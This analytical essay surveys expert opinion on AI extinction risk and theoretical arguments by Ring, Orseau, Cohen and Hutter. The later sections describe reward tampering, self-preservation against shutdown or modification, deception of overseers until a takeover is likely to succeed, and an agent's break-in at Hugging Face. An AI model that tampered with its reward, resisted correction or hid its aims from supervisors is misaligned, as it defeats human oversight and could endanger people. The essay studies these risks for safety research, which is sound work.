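Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression six weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.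 Kavukcuoglu also credited Google's own chips and heavy investment, as Qué! reported in *Google lo admite* (2026).

The two accounts could both be true. AI might do a large share of the work while ideas get harder to find, so Google needs its help just to maintain the old pace. Four versions of one generation of models also amount to fewer than four separate advances. But Google has reason to sound impressive in a newspaper interview and modest in a safety report. Its safety framework has thresholds for both the acceleration and the automation of AI research, so a finding that AI had greatly sped up research could require the company to add protections.

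The plan's assumption about acceleration has held up well. Shah and colleagues called acceleration plausible in 2025, and the head of their company now says a mild form of it is happening. Outsiders can learn little about continuity from the 2026 statements, because Google has not published how much research effort, human and automated, went into each model. The continuity assumption is also hard to test in principle, because if automated research counts as effort, almost any leap in ability could be attributed to a large increase in effort.

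The time available for safety work looks less secure. The four releases came about 12 days apart, and the safety report for the first runs to more than 90 pages. Related models can share many of the same tests, so this pace may be manageable for now. If the pace increases, Shah and colleagues want AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect AI to help safety and capability research about equally at first, since both involve running experiments and preparing data, but say it is hard to predict which will benefit more later. Better capabilities show up quickly in test scores, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may go unnoticed until the model does something harmful.

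## What do other reinforcement-learning researchers think?

Barto, Sutton, Silver and the leaders of DeepMind are the best-known people in reinforcement learning, but they may not be typical. Thousands of others work on the subject, and few of them have given interviews about its dangers. The evidence about their views comes from public statements by some of them and from surveys of AI researchers in general.

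### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it. TechSpot listed Hassabis among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and some AI textbook authors. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the names are probably genuine.

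The sentence gives no probability, date or cause. Two researchers could both sign it even if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%. One person might be thinking of an agent that escapes control, and another of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

A missing name is even harder to interpret, because the person may never have been asked, may avoid petitions, or may dislike the comparison with nuclear war. Sutton's talks are a much better guide to his views than any list of signatures.

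Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, complained that the press had read too much into researchers' signatures on an earlier open letter about AI's future. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, published the letter in January 2015. Many of Littman's colleagues signed it because they wanted to avoid possible pitfalls, but he thought the press treated some of its phrases as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable.

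### Littman's case against a machine uprising

Littman (2015) answered the letter on 28 January with *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, published in Live Science. He called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". He has put the chance of human extinction from badly built AI at essentially zero, whereas Legg, asked the same question, put it as high as 50%.

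Littman argued mainly against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI reaches human level and then improves itself extremely fast. He said that faster computers need expensive factories as well as clever designs, and that physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. Both points are true, but neither shows that the limits are anywhere near human intelligence.

He also argued from the mathematics of computation. He wrote that most problems people associate with intelligence are "NP-complete", which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. His example, factoring large numbers, is a poor one because nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that it is.

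Planning the shortest round trip is a better example. If the bottle robot has to visit 12 bottles and return to its starting point, it has about 240 million possible routes. With 20 bottles, it has more than a billion billion. But a robot that always goes to the nearest remaining bottle will usually find a tolerable route, and a better planner will find a better one. Littman accepted that people "cheat" in a similar way, by using simplified mental models of the world. A machine could use simplified models too, perhaps better ones, so the difficulty of finding perfect solutions doesn't limit AI to human-level performance.

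His argument is stronger where knowledge has to come from the world. He pointed out that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself, so a machine can't work out everything by thinking. Silver and Sutton similarly said that slow experiments might limit self-improvement. This is a reason to doubt an explosion within days, but a weaker reason to doubt rapid progress over several years.

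Even if Littman is right about the intelligence explosion, other dangers remain. DeepMind's safety plan assumes fairly smooth progress and still treats misaligned AI as a possible cause of disaster. In 2015, Littman took some more immediate dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations.

### How far away is the problem?

Littman gave a different reason for doubt in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, a later discussion with Kaufman. He expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but only after many breakthroughs, and he thought nobody could usefully work on the risks of superintelligence before then. He also objected that people who study those risks make deductions without testing them. "I think it's a mistake to think of intelligence as a physical quantity," he added by email.

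Yet Littman was already working on one of the problems that worry those people. He told Kaufman that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem and useful for present technology. But he didn't think it would help with superintelligence, because nobody knew what such a system would look like. Someone who expects powerful AI to develop from present methods could support the same research and be more hopeful about it.

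This objection also weakens as AI improves, since it depends on how many breakthroughs are still needed. Littman told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that reinforcement learning "still doesn't feel solved to me". He said current systems need exhausting amounts of data and don't make the creative leaps that animals can. He thought learning from experience worked well in mathematics, but that household robots were very far behind. These remarks about how machines learn don't show what he now thinks about the risk of extinction.

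Littman's most recent direct comments on fear of AI are in Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), where he said that "we're in charge here. Programs are not in charge, they're programs." That describes who has authority, but people can be in charge of a program and still fail to control it. For example, OpenAI's staff were in charge of the agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

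Littman understands the argument he doubts. Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, describes how Littman asked an image generator for a globe made of paper clips, as a joke about the thought experiment in which an AI turns the Earth into them. Littman explained to Baek why such an AI would stop people from switching it off. The generator produced a harmless picture for his office wall, as expected of an image program with no long-term goal.

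Outside reinforcement learning, the machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan is also dismissive. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that it does harm when it dominates public debate. Jordan attributed much of the alarm to naive young employees who have never built real products, a description that may fit some people but doesn't fit Legg or Hassabis.

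### What 2,778 researchers answered in 2023

Surveys are more useful here because a few outspoken people can't show what is typical. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each person got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

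| What respondents gave the probability of | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Range covered by the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The experts who responded did not share a single view. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, but on two of the three questions, half gave 5% or less. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

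Asked separately about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. So Hassabis's "cautious optimism" would not stand out among AI researchers, and Littman's near-zero estimate is lower than most.

Littman also wrote in 2015 that AI researchers were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues described the argument for one in their surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level.

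Littman's view that the public misunderstands AI is more widely shared. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

### How wording changes the figures

The second question in the table should not have produced the highest estimates. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned them at random, and the gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

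Forecasts of dates varied even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

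A median of 5% is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't measure the risk itself. The figure is also three years old, and in just the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI that could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, so the views of the rest could change the result completely. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share among everyone invited would be about 9% if none of the nonrespondents gave that answer, and about 94% if all of them did. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

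A survey of the audience at a Harvard event shows how strongly selection can affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% before the event, on a slightly changed version of the first question in the table. The organisers also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but the difference is probably so large mainly because people who attend an event about existential risk are unusually worried about it.

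AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 survey by its lead author, gives good reasons to think that selection had a much smaller effect on that survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole group. The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

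The answers from people who had hardly thought about the subject are good evidence against selection bias, but they also make the figure less informative. Someone who has never considered the question may type 5% just because it sounds small.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues mention that learning the arguments may have persuaded people, or that people who were already worried may have looked for them.

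Their paper also reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Readers should ignore this figure, because the paper gives the same group's median for that outcome as 5%, and the two can't both be right.

### Surveys since 2023

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey 53% larger than the one from 2023. They asked people what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of false information is almost certain could reasonably name false information. In the 2023 survey, 86% considered its spread a substantial or extreme concern.

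AI Impacts considers the newer survey weaker because only 4% of the people contacted responded and the researchers excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but a lower response rate leaves more room for selection bias.

Opinion may have shifted again. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 which speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one.

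Some of the difference may be a real change of mind after three years of rapid progress. But the earlier question was about AI progress in general over five years, and respondents had to assume that any change would affect every project equally. Someone could want slower progress at the frontier and faster progress in medical uses of AI.

### Where are the reinforcement-learning researchers?

Some other reinforcement-learning researchers took part in the 2023 survey. The participants who agreed to be named include Martha White, who works on reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta; Balaraman Ravindran, a former student of Barto's; and Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo. Their individual answers are anonymous.

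Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but didn't break down the answers about risk by area. They broke them down by region, by whether respondents worked in a university or in industry, and by how much thought respondents had given the subject. Reinforcement-learning researchers could be more worried than other AI researchers because they see agents exploit badly written rewards, or less worried because they see how often agents fail to learn anything.

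A breakdown by area would help, but it could show only a large difference between reinforcement-learning researchers and others. If one in 10 of the 1,321 people who answered the first question worked mainly on reinforcement learning, the margin of error on their mean answer would be about 4 percentage points either way, because the answers vary so much, and that is before counting any effect of selection.

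The survey is also a poor guide to what the field's founders think. Respondents had typically spent only five years in their area. Invitations went to people who had published at the six venues in 2022, which could easily have left out researchers who had retired or whose companies kept their research private.

The survey also asked about Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, which is closer to the argument about rewards. In it, advanced AI gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is essentially Barto's King Midas problem. Of the respondents, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which is close to what Littman told Kaufman.

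The survey also asked what at least some leading AI systems would be like in 2043. Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which would include tricks like knocking over the bin. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

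## Why would an ideal reward maximizer seize its reward channel?

Marcus Hutter and several of his co-authors have argued that one kind of AI agent would very probably act to gain power. They reasoned from theory rather than from observations of existing systems, asking what the best possible reward maximizer would do and whether a less perfect but very capable one would have the same reasons to do it.

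Hutter introduced the ideal agent, AIXI, in 2000. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents like AIXI that could rewrite what they observe. In 2022 Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne described how a capable agent might discover that it had this ability, and why people might not survive its actions after that.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI starts out knowing only that some computer program could produce its surroundings. It treats every such program as a possible description of the world, including how the world determines reward. A program remains a candidate as long as it would have produced exactly the observations and rewards that AIXI received, given the actions AIXI has taken.

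AIXI weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, which favors simple explanations. AIXI then works out what every surviving program predicts for each possible action, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a compact form of the calculation. Slightly simplified, it is:

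ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), added up over every program q that fits the history h

V(h, a) = Σ ξ(o | h, a) × [r + max V(h′, a′)], added up over every possible observation o

Here |q| is the length of program q, and ξ(o | h, a) is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting observation o after action a. The reward r is part of the observation. The new history h′ is h with a and o added. V(h, a) is the value of action a, and AIXI takes the action with the highest value. The "max" reflects the assumption that AIXI will choose its next action, a′, the same way. The calculation covers a fixed number of future steps, or discounts later rewards, so that the total stays finite.

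Suppose the bottle robot used this method and only two programs still fit after its first five working days. In the 10-bit program, the canteen has 10 bottles every day. In the 12-bit program, it has them only on weekdays. (A real description of an office would be vastly longer.) The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the robot gives the first program a probability of 80% and the second 20%. On Saturday, the canteen is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 expected bottles, compared with two certain bottles nearby, so the robot goes to the canteen. If it finds nothing there, it permanently rules out the 10-bit program.

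AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. From the Saturday trip, the robot also learns what to do on every later Saturday, and the calculation includes that benefit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI therefore explores only while it expects the information to be useful.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. Computers can approximate AIXI by trying more programs for longer, but the simplest approximations need enormously more computing power for each modest improvement.

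AIXI is useful as an upper limit on performance. No other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, if simpler environments count for more, as described above. A specialised program may beat it in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter based their measure of intelligence on the same average, so AIXI gets the top score by definition. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a combustion engine.

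AIXI is useful for studying safety because nobody can blame its faults on a lack of intelligence. If the best possible reward maximizer would do something terrible, making a reward maximizer more intelligent will not prevent it.

### The delusion box

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the LessWrong reference page *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau turned the idea into a formal model in which the agent's observations first pass through a "delusion box". The box runs a program that initially changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one of its own at any step. The delusion box stands for anything that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as a points counter that the bottle robot can rewrite.

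Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward, at most 1 per step | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Shows itself the goal being reached, if that is quicker than reaching it |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict |
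| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned about its environment by a later date | Makes no lasting use of it, because its own program has little to teach it |

They calculated that the reward-seeking agent will use a delusion box once the probability that one exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects from honest work. With an honest reward of 0.6 a step, this threshold is about 71%. It is high because they made the assumptions least favourable to tampering: if there is no box, an agent that tries to use one gets nothing, while an agent that keeps working gets the maximum reward. An agent that could try once and then go back to work would need far less confidence.

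The goal-seeking agent will fake success more readily, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes three, the agent will fake it once the probability of a delusion box exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%. So replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the agent judges success by what it observes.

Genewein and colleagues describe a modern system similar to the prediction-seeking agent. They note that even a question-answering system that aims only to reduce its future prediction errors has a reason to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

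Ring and Orseau compared the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent stays clear-headed, because it alters only its reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they see, so they can no longer observe their environment.

An agent that just sat still with its reward at maximum would be useless but harmless. In the second half of the paper, however, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. In their simple case, the agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 while it stays unchanged and 0 afterwards, so it maximises reward by avoiding being changed. In this case, a reward-seeking agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival.

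They called their results "statements" and backed them with "arguments" because many of the arguments fall short of formal proof. The exact match with a survival agent holds only in the special case, but a similar motive would arise in other cases, because an agent that has a perfect source of reward still has to keep it.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Cohen and Hutter co-wrote, concludes from this that nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, even though it is the best agent at earning reward, because it would eventually turn to "reward hijacking".

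Ring and Orseau thought a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but they were asking whether an agent does what its design intends. An agent can do that and still be dangerous. For example, one that wants to learn about the human body has no reason of its own to ask for consent. Genewein and colleagues, who include Orseau, are more hopeful. They expect such an agent to dislike irreversible changes and to favour cooperation, since it can share knowledge without losing it. But getting more knowledge takes energy and laboratories, which an agent can't share without having less for itself.

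### Two explanations for the same reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent was already confident that a delusion box existed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked how an agent would come to suspect that it could tamper with its reward.

They began by removing the difficulty that worries Barto, the choice of what to measure. Their thought experiment uses a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) with a screen that shows how well the world is going, as a number between 0 and 1 that is always right. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. An agent that worked to raise the number on the box would be improving the world, so nobody could say the designers had chosen the wrong goal.

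Once the agent has a long record of rewards, two explanations fit it perfectly. The box hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. The designers want the agent to believe the box hypothesis, but the two numbers have always been the same, so nothing in the record favours it.

Ordinary feedback has the same ambiguity. If a user types in a satisfaction score, as in Silver and Sutton's scheme, the reward might depend on the user being satisfied or on someone typing a high number. An agent that took over the world would hardly satisfy the user, but it could still type the number. Better measurements do not remove the ambiguity, because every measurement must reach the agent through some physical channel.

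Cohen went through the argument one assumption at a time in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of possible sources of its reward at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out treating the camera hypothesis as far less likely than the box hypothesis.
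4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. The agent can act in so many ways that some course of action would probably let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an experiment. While the box shows 0.6, the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent has not misunderstood anything, because the designers set up the equipment to base the reward on what the camera sees.

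One of the interviewers suggested that the designers could teach the agent that such rewards don't count by holding up the paper a few times during training, and Cohen imagined a button that marks those rewards as invalid. The agent could then hypothesize that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis also fits the whole record, though it is slightly longer.

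Reward could also be something beyond the camera, such as the number that travels down the wire or the number stored in memory. An experiment can rule out the hypothesis that reward is something far from the agent, but no observation can refute the hypothesis that reward is the signal itself. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for reward hacking, because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

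### When does the test pay?

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task. If the camera hypothesis is true, using the paper will give it 1.0 per step from the first try. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.6 by spending one step on the test, then returns to its task.

| | Camera hypothesis is true | Box hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
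| Never test | 600 | 600 |
| Test once, then act on the result | 1,000 | 599.4 |

If p is the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, testing pays when:

400 × p > 0.6 × (1 − p)

This is true for any p above 0.6/400.6, or about 0.0015. The agent should test even if it is 99.8% sure that the box hypothesis is right, because a failed test loses little reward and a successful one increases its reward for the rest of its life.

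AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program, so this threshold can be expressed as a difference in program length. Suppose only the two hypotheses are left and the program for the camera hypothesis is longer. Testing is worthwhile if that program is up to nine bits longer, which gives odds of 1 to 512, but not if it is 10 bits longer, which gives odds of 1 to 1,024. If the agent had a million steps left, testing would be worthwhile up to 19 bits. A future 1,000 times as long makes up for only 10 more bits, so small differences in how the agent describes the world can matter more than how far ahead it plans.

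Good supervision can do a lot to prevent the experiment, because the threshold also rises with the chance that somebody would notice the paper and switch the agent off at once. If that chance were 1%, testing would be worthwhile only when p was above about 0.017. With a 10% chance, p would have to be above about 0.17. If the chance were above about 40%, the agent would leave the camera alone even when certain of the camera hypothesis.

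Cohen expects a very intelligent agent to find an experiment that sacrifices little reward anyway, but the agent might not need one. A smudge on the lens that makes 0.6 look like 0.8 would let it tell the hypotheses apart without taking any action. Cameras, sensors and human raters often produce errors like this.

### From a piece of paper to a fortress

An agent that has accepted the camera hypothesis tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera at every step from then on. The paper showing the 1 might fall down, or somebody might remove it, so people who would correct the agent threaten its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version in which the agent gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, and might then eliminate any real person who could take it off.

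One of the interviewers asked Cohen why the agent would not do something easier, such as changing a line of its own code to keep its reward at maximum. Cohen answered that this would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off, and it would lose all its later reward. Whichever part of the channel the agent takes over, it also has to stop people from taking that part back.

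The agent then has a reason to keep adding protection. Suppose it has a million steps ahead of it at the full reward of one point per step, and a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything. Cutting that risk to one in 10 million adds 0.9 points to its expected total. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no other use for the energy this takes. It could guard against asteroids and cosmic rays as well as people.

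People need energy too, for example to grow food. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of their argument published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that the agent would compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". If it won, people would have none left. They concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

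This last step is less secure than the ones before it. Cohen told the University of Oxford that the agent would always use more energy to strengthen its fortress. But he told Hear This Idea that once the agent was almost certain of getting full reward forever, it would be less inclined to do things nobody had done before, because something might go wrong. He was explaining why the agent would not take its own computer apart, but the same caution could apply to covering the Earth with asteroid defences. Discounting also limits the fortress. With a discount rate of 0.99 per step, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes about 0.004% of the return, so the agent would gain almost nothing by preparing for an asteroid that would arrive long after that. Even a limited fortress would be bad for anybody the agent regarded as a threat.

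Whether the agent tries to seize the channel depends on its chance of success. Suppose honest work for 1,000 steps earns a reward of 600, while an attempt to seize the channel earns 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because people switch the agent off. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 60%. Until then the agent does better by working honestly, even though it already accepts the camera hypothesis. Cohen similarly said that an agent too weak to take over would be choosing poorly if it did anything that looked bad.

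As Byrnes also warned, good behaviour from such an agent would be weak evidence that it was safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, goes further, arguing that the mere possibility of tampering later gives an agent reasons to protect itself and deceive people now. Before a takeover, it might pursue its ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

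By the same calculation, an agent that already earned 0.95 a step would need a 95% chance of success before it rebelled. An agent that does well under the existing arrangement therefore has less to gain by overturning it, though it may still want to make sure that the arrangement lasts.

### Which assumptions carry the most weight?

The argument depends most on the agent's starting odds (assumption 3) and on whether any course of action could give it lasting control (assumption 5).

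**Starting odds.** If the agent initially considers the camera hypothesis hopeless, it never tests it and keeps pursuing what the designers meant. Cohen thinks a chess program would be like this. "I get reward for winning" is a very short explanation, while the alternative has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a way to access that computer. If this took 1,000 extra bits to describe, no realistic future would be long enough to justify a test. But an agent that works in the physical world already has to understand computers and cameras, so adding the camera to its explanation takes far fewer extra bits.

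That is plausible, but "much less" has to mean roughly 10 bits in the example with 1,000 steps, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real system. Neural networks also don't weight programs by length.

Even AIXI may or may not seize its reward channel, depending on its starting weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with badly chosen weights, AIXI may never learn to act optimally. For example, if the weights strongly favour worlds in which touching the camera leads to zero reward forever, AIXI will not touch it, so it will never find out that it was wrong. The paper adds that better exploration can fix such faults. In this case, better exploration would also lead the agent to pick up the piece of paper.

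**Lasting control.** The catastrophe depends mostly on this assumption. Without it, the agent might still discover that the camera determines its reward, and even hold up the paper, but people could take the paper away and switch the agent off, leaving them with a broken product. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard, but he doesn't think an agent needs robots to do it, because one that can only write text can still persuade people to act.

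Cohen considers it fairly obvious that a more advanced agent will beat a weaker one if winning is possible. But skill does not overcome every disadvantage. A chess grandmaster who starts with only a king and a few pawns will lose to a decent amateur with a full set, and people likewise start with control of the power stations, the police and the off switch. If this assumption fails, the agent still has an incentive to seize its reward channel, but people may be able to stop it.

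People could also ask other AI systems to guard the agent. Cohen thinks this would fail because the strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all the guards, which would have no reason to refuse. His argument holds only if the guards are also reward maximizers that have accepted their own versions of the camera hypothesis. A guard with a different kind of goal might refuse the offer and alert people.

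An agent that never forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from will not tamper with its reward on purpose. Cohen argues that such an agent will also be bad at unfamiliar work. He imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to quickly form and test hypotheses about what earns points in each game. This is a good reason to expect a general-purpose agent to form hypotheses about its reward, but a weak reason to expect the same of a system that does a single job.

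**Rational planning.** An agent might think of both hypotheses and still not test them. Cohen takes this possibility seriously because he has designed such an agent, a pessimistic one that avoids novelty. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do test them, unless someone deliberately builds them not to.

An agent that cares only about the near future has less reason to run the test, because it has less time to benefit from the result. With five steps left in the worked example, the test is worthwhile only if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 0.23. With one step left, the probability must be above 0.6. An agent with so little time would also gain nothing from a fortress.

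All six assumptions presuppose that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. AIXI does so by definition. Some critics object that reward shapes a system during training without becoming its goal, and only experiments on trained systems can show how often they are right.

### Universal agents without rewards, and with a body

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeated the 2022 conclusion, writing that AIXI would arguably seek power "even at the expense of its creators", whatever form of reward the creators chose. They therefore extended the theory to agents that maximise something other than reward. In their version, a designer can give a value to each possible history of actions and observations, and the agent tries to maximise expected value.

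This gives designers more choice, but it does not make the agent safe. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also assigned a value to each history instead of receiving a reward, and it still used the delusion box. To prevent this, the value would have to depend on something the agent cannot fake. One candidate is the agent's own model of the world, which *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes as a way to avoid tampering.

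Wyeth and Hutter also gave an example that shows why an agent would act to survive. The agent can safely get a reward of 1 per step, or it can try for 2 with a 50% chance each time that everything ends before it receives the reward. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing safety is worth 1 in total, while always choosing the risk is worth only 2/3, so the agent gives up the larger reward to keep existing.

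The result would be different if all the rewards were negative, because shutdown would then be better than continuing. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in such agents. So a reward maximizer has a reason to survive only if being on is worth more than being off. In the camera example, subtracting 1 from every reward would make honest work worth −0.4 a step and perfect tampering worth 0. If being switched off also counts as 0, the agent would have no reason to build a fortress. It would do better switched off than working, so it might misbehave until somebody switched it off.

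Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI also can't think of itself as part of its environment, because no program can compute AIXI and so it can't exist in any of the worlds it considers. But an agent that protects itself has to understand that it runs on a computer that somebody could unplug. Ring and Orseau had to add this vulnerability to their model by hand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is part of an effort to fix this with agents that can reason about worlds containing other universal agents. That makes the theory more realistic and removes one excuse for dismissing the argument about survival.

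Some recent theoretical work is more reassuring. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a variant of AIXI that hands control to a mentor when it predicts a very low reward. An ideal agent's behaviour therefore depends a good deal on its design.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a large model to predict huge amounts of data can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's prediction step, and that developers can add planning on top. They present this argument as incomplete and note that current models still struggle with continual learning and robust planning. If the comparison holds, the theory will become more relevant as developers improve those abilities.

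### How worried is Hutter?

Hutter co-wrote the statement about the survival of humanity, one of the bleakest from any well-known reinforcement-learning researcher. In the same article, he and Cohen asked policymakers to consider laws against such agents, and suggested a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. They also hoped that persuasion might work, because so few groups were trying to build such advanced agents. That hope looks weaker in 2026, now that investors have put more than a billion dollars into Silver's company alone.

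But Hutter does not think that all advanced AI would end this way. The 2022 argument applies to agents that satisfy its assumptions, and he and Cohen asked researchers to look for designs that break those assumptions. He had already worked on such designs with colleagues at DeepMind. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked whether sufficiently capable agents would always find ways to bypass their intended goals, and they thought there were remedies.

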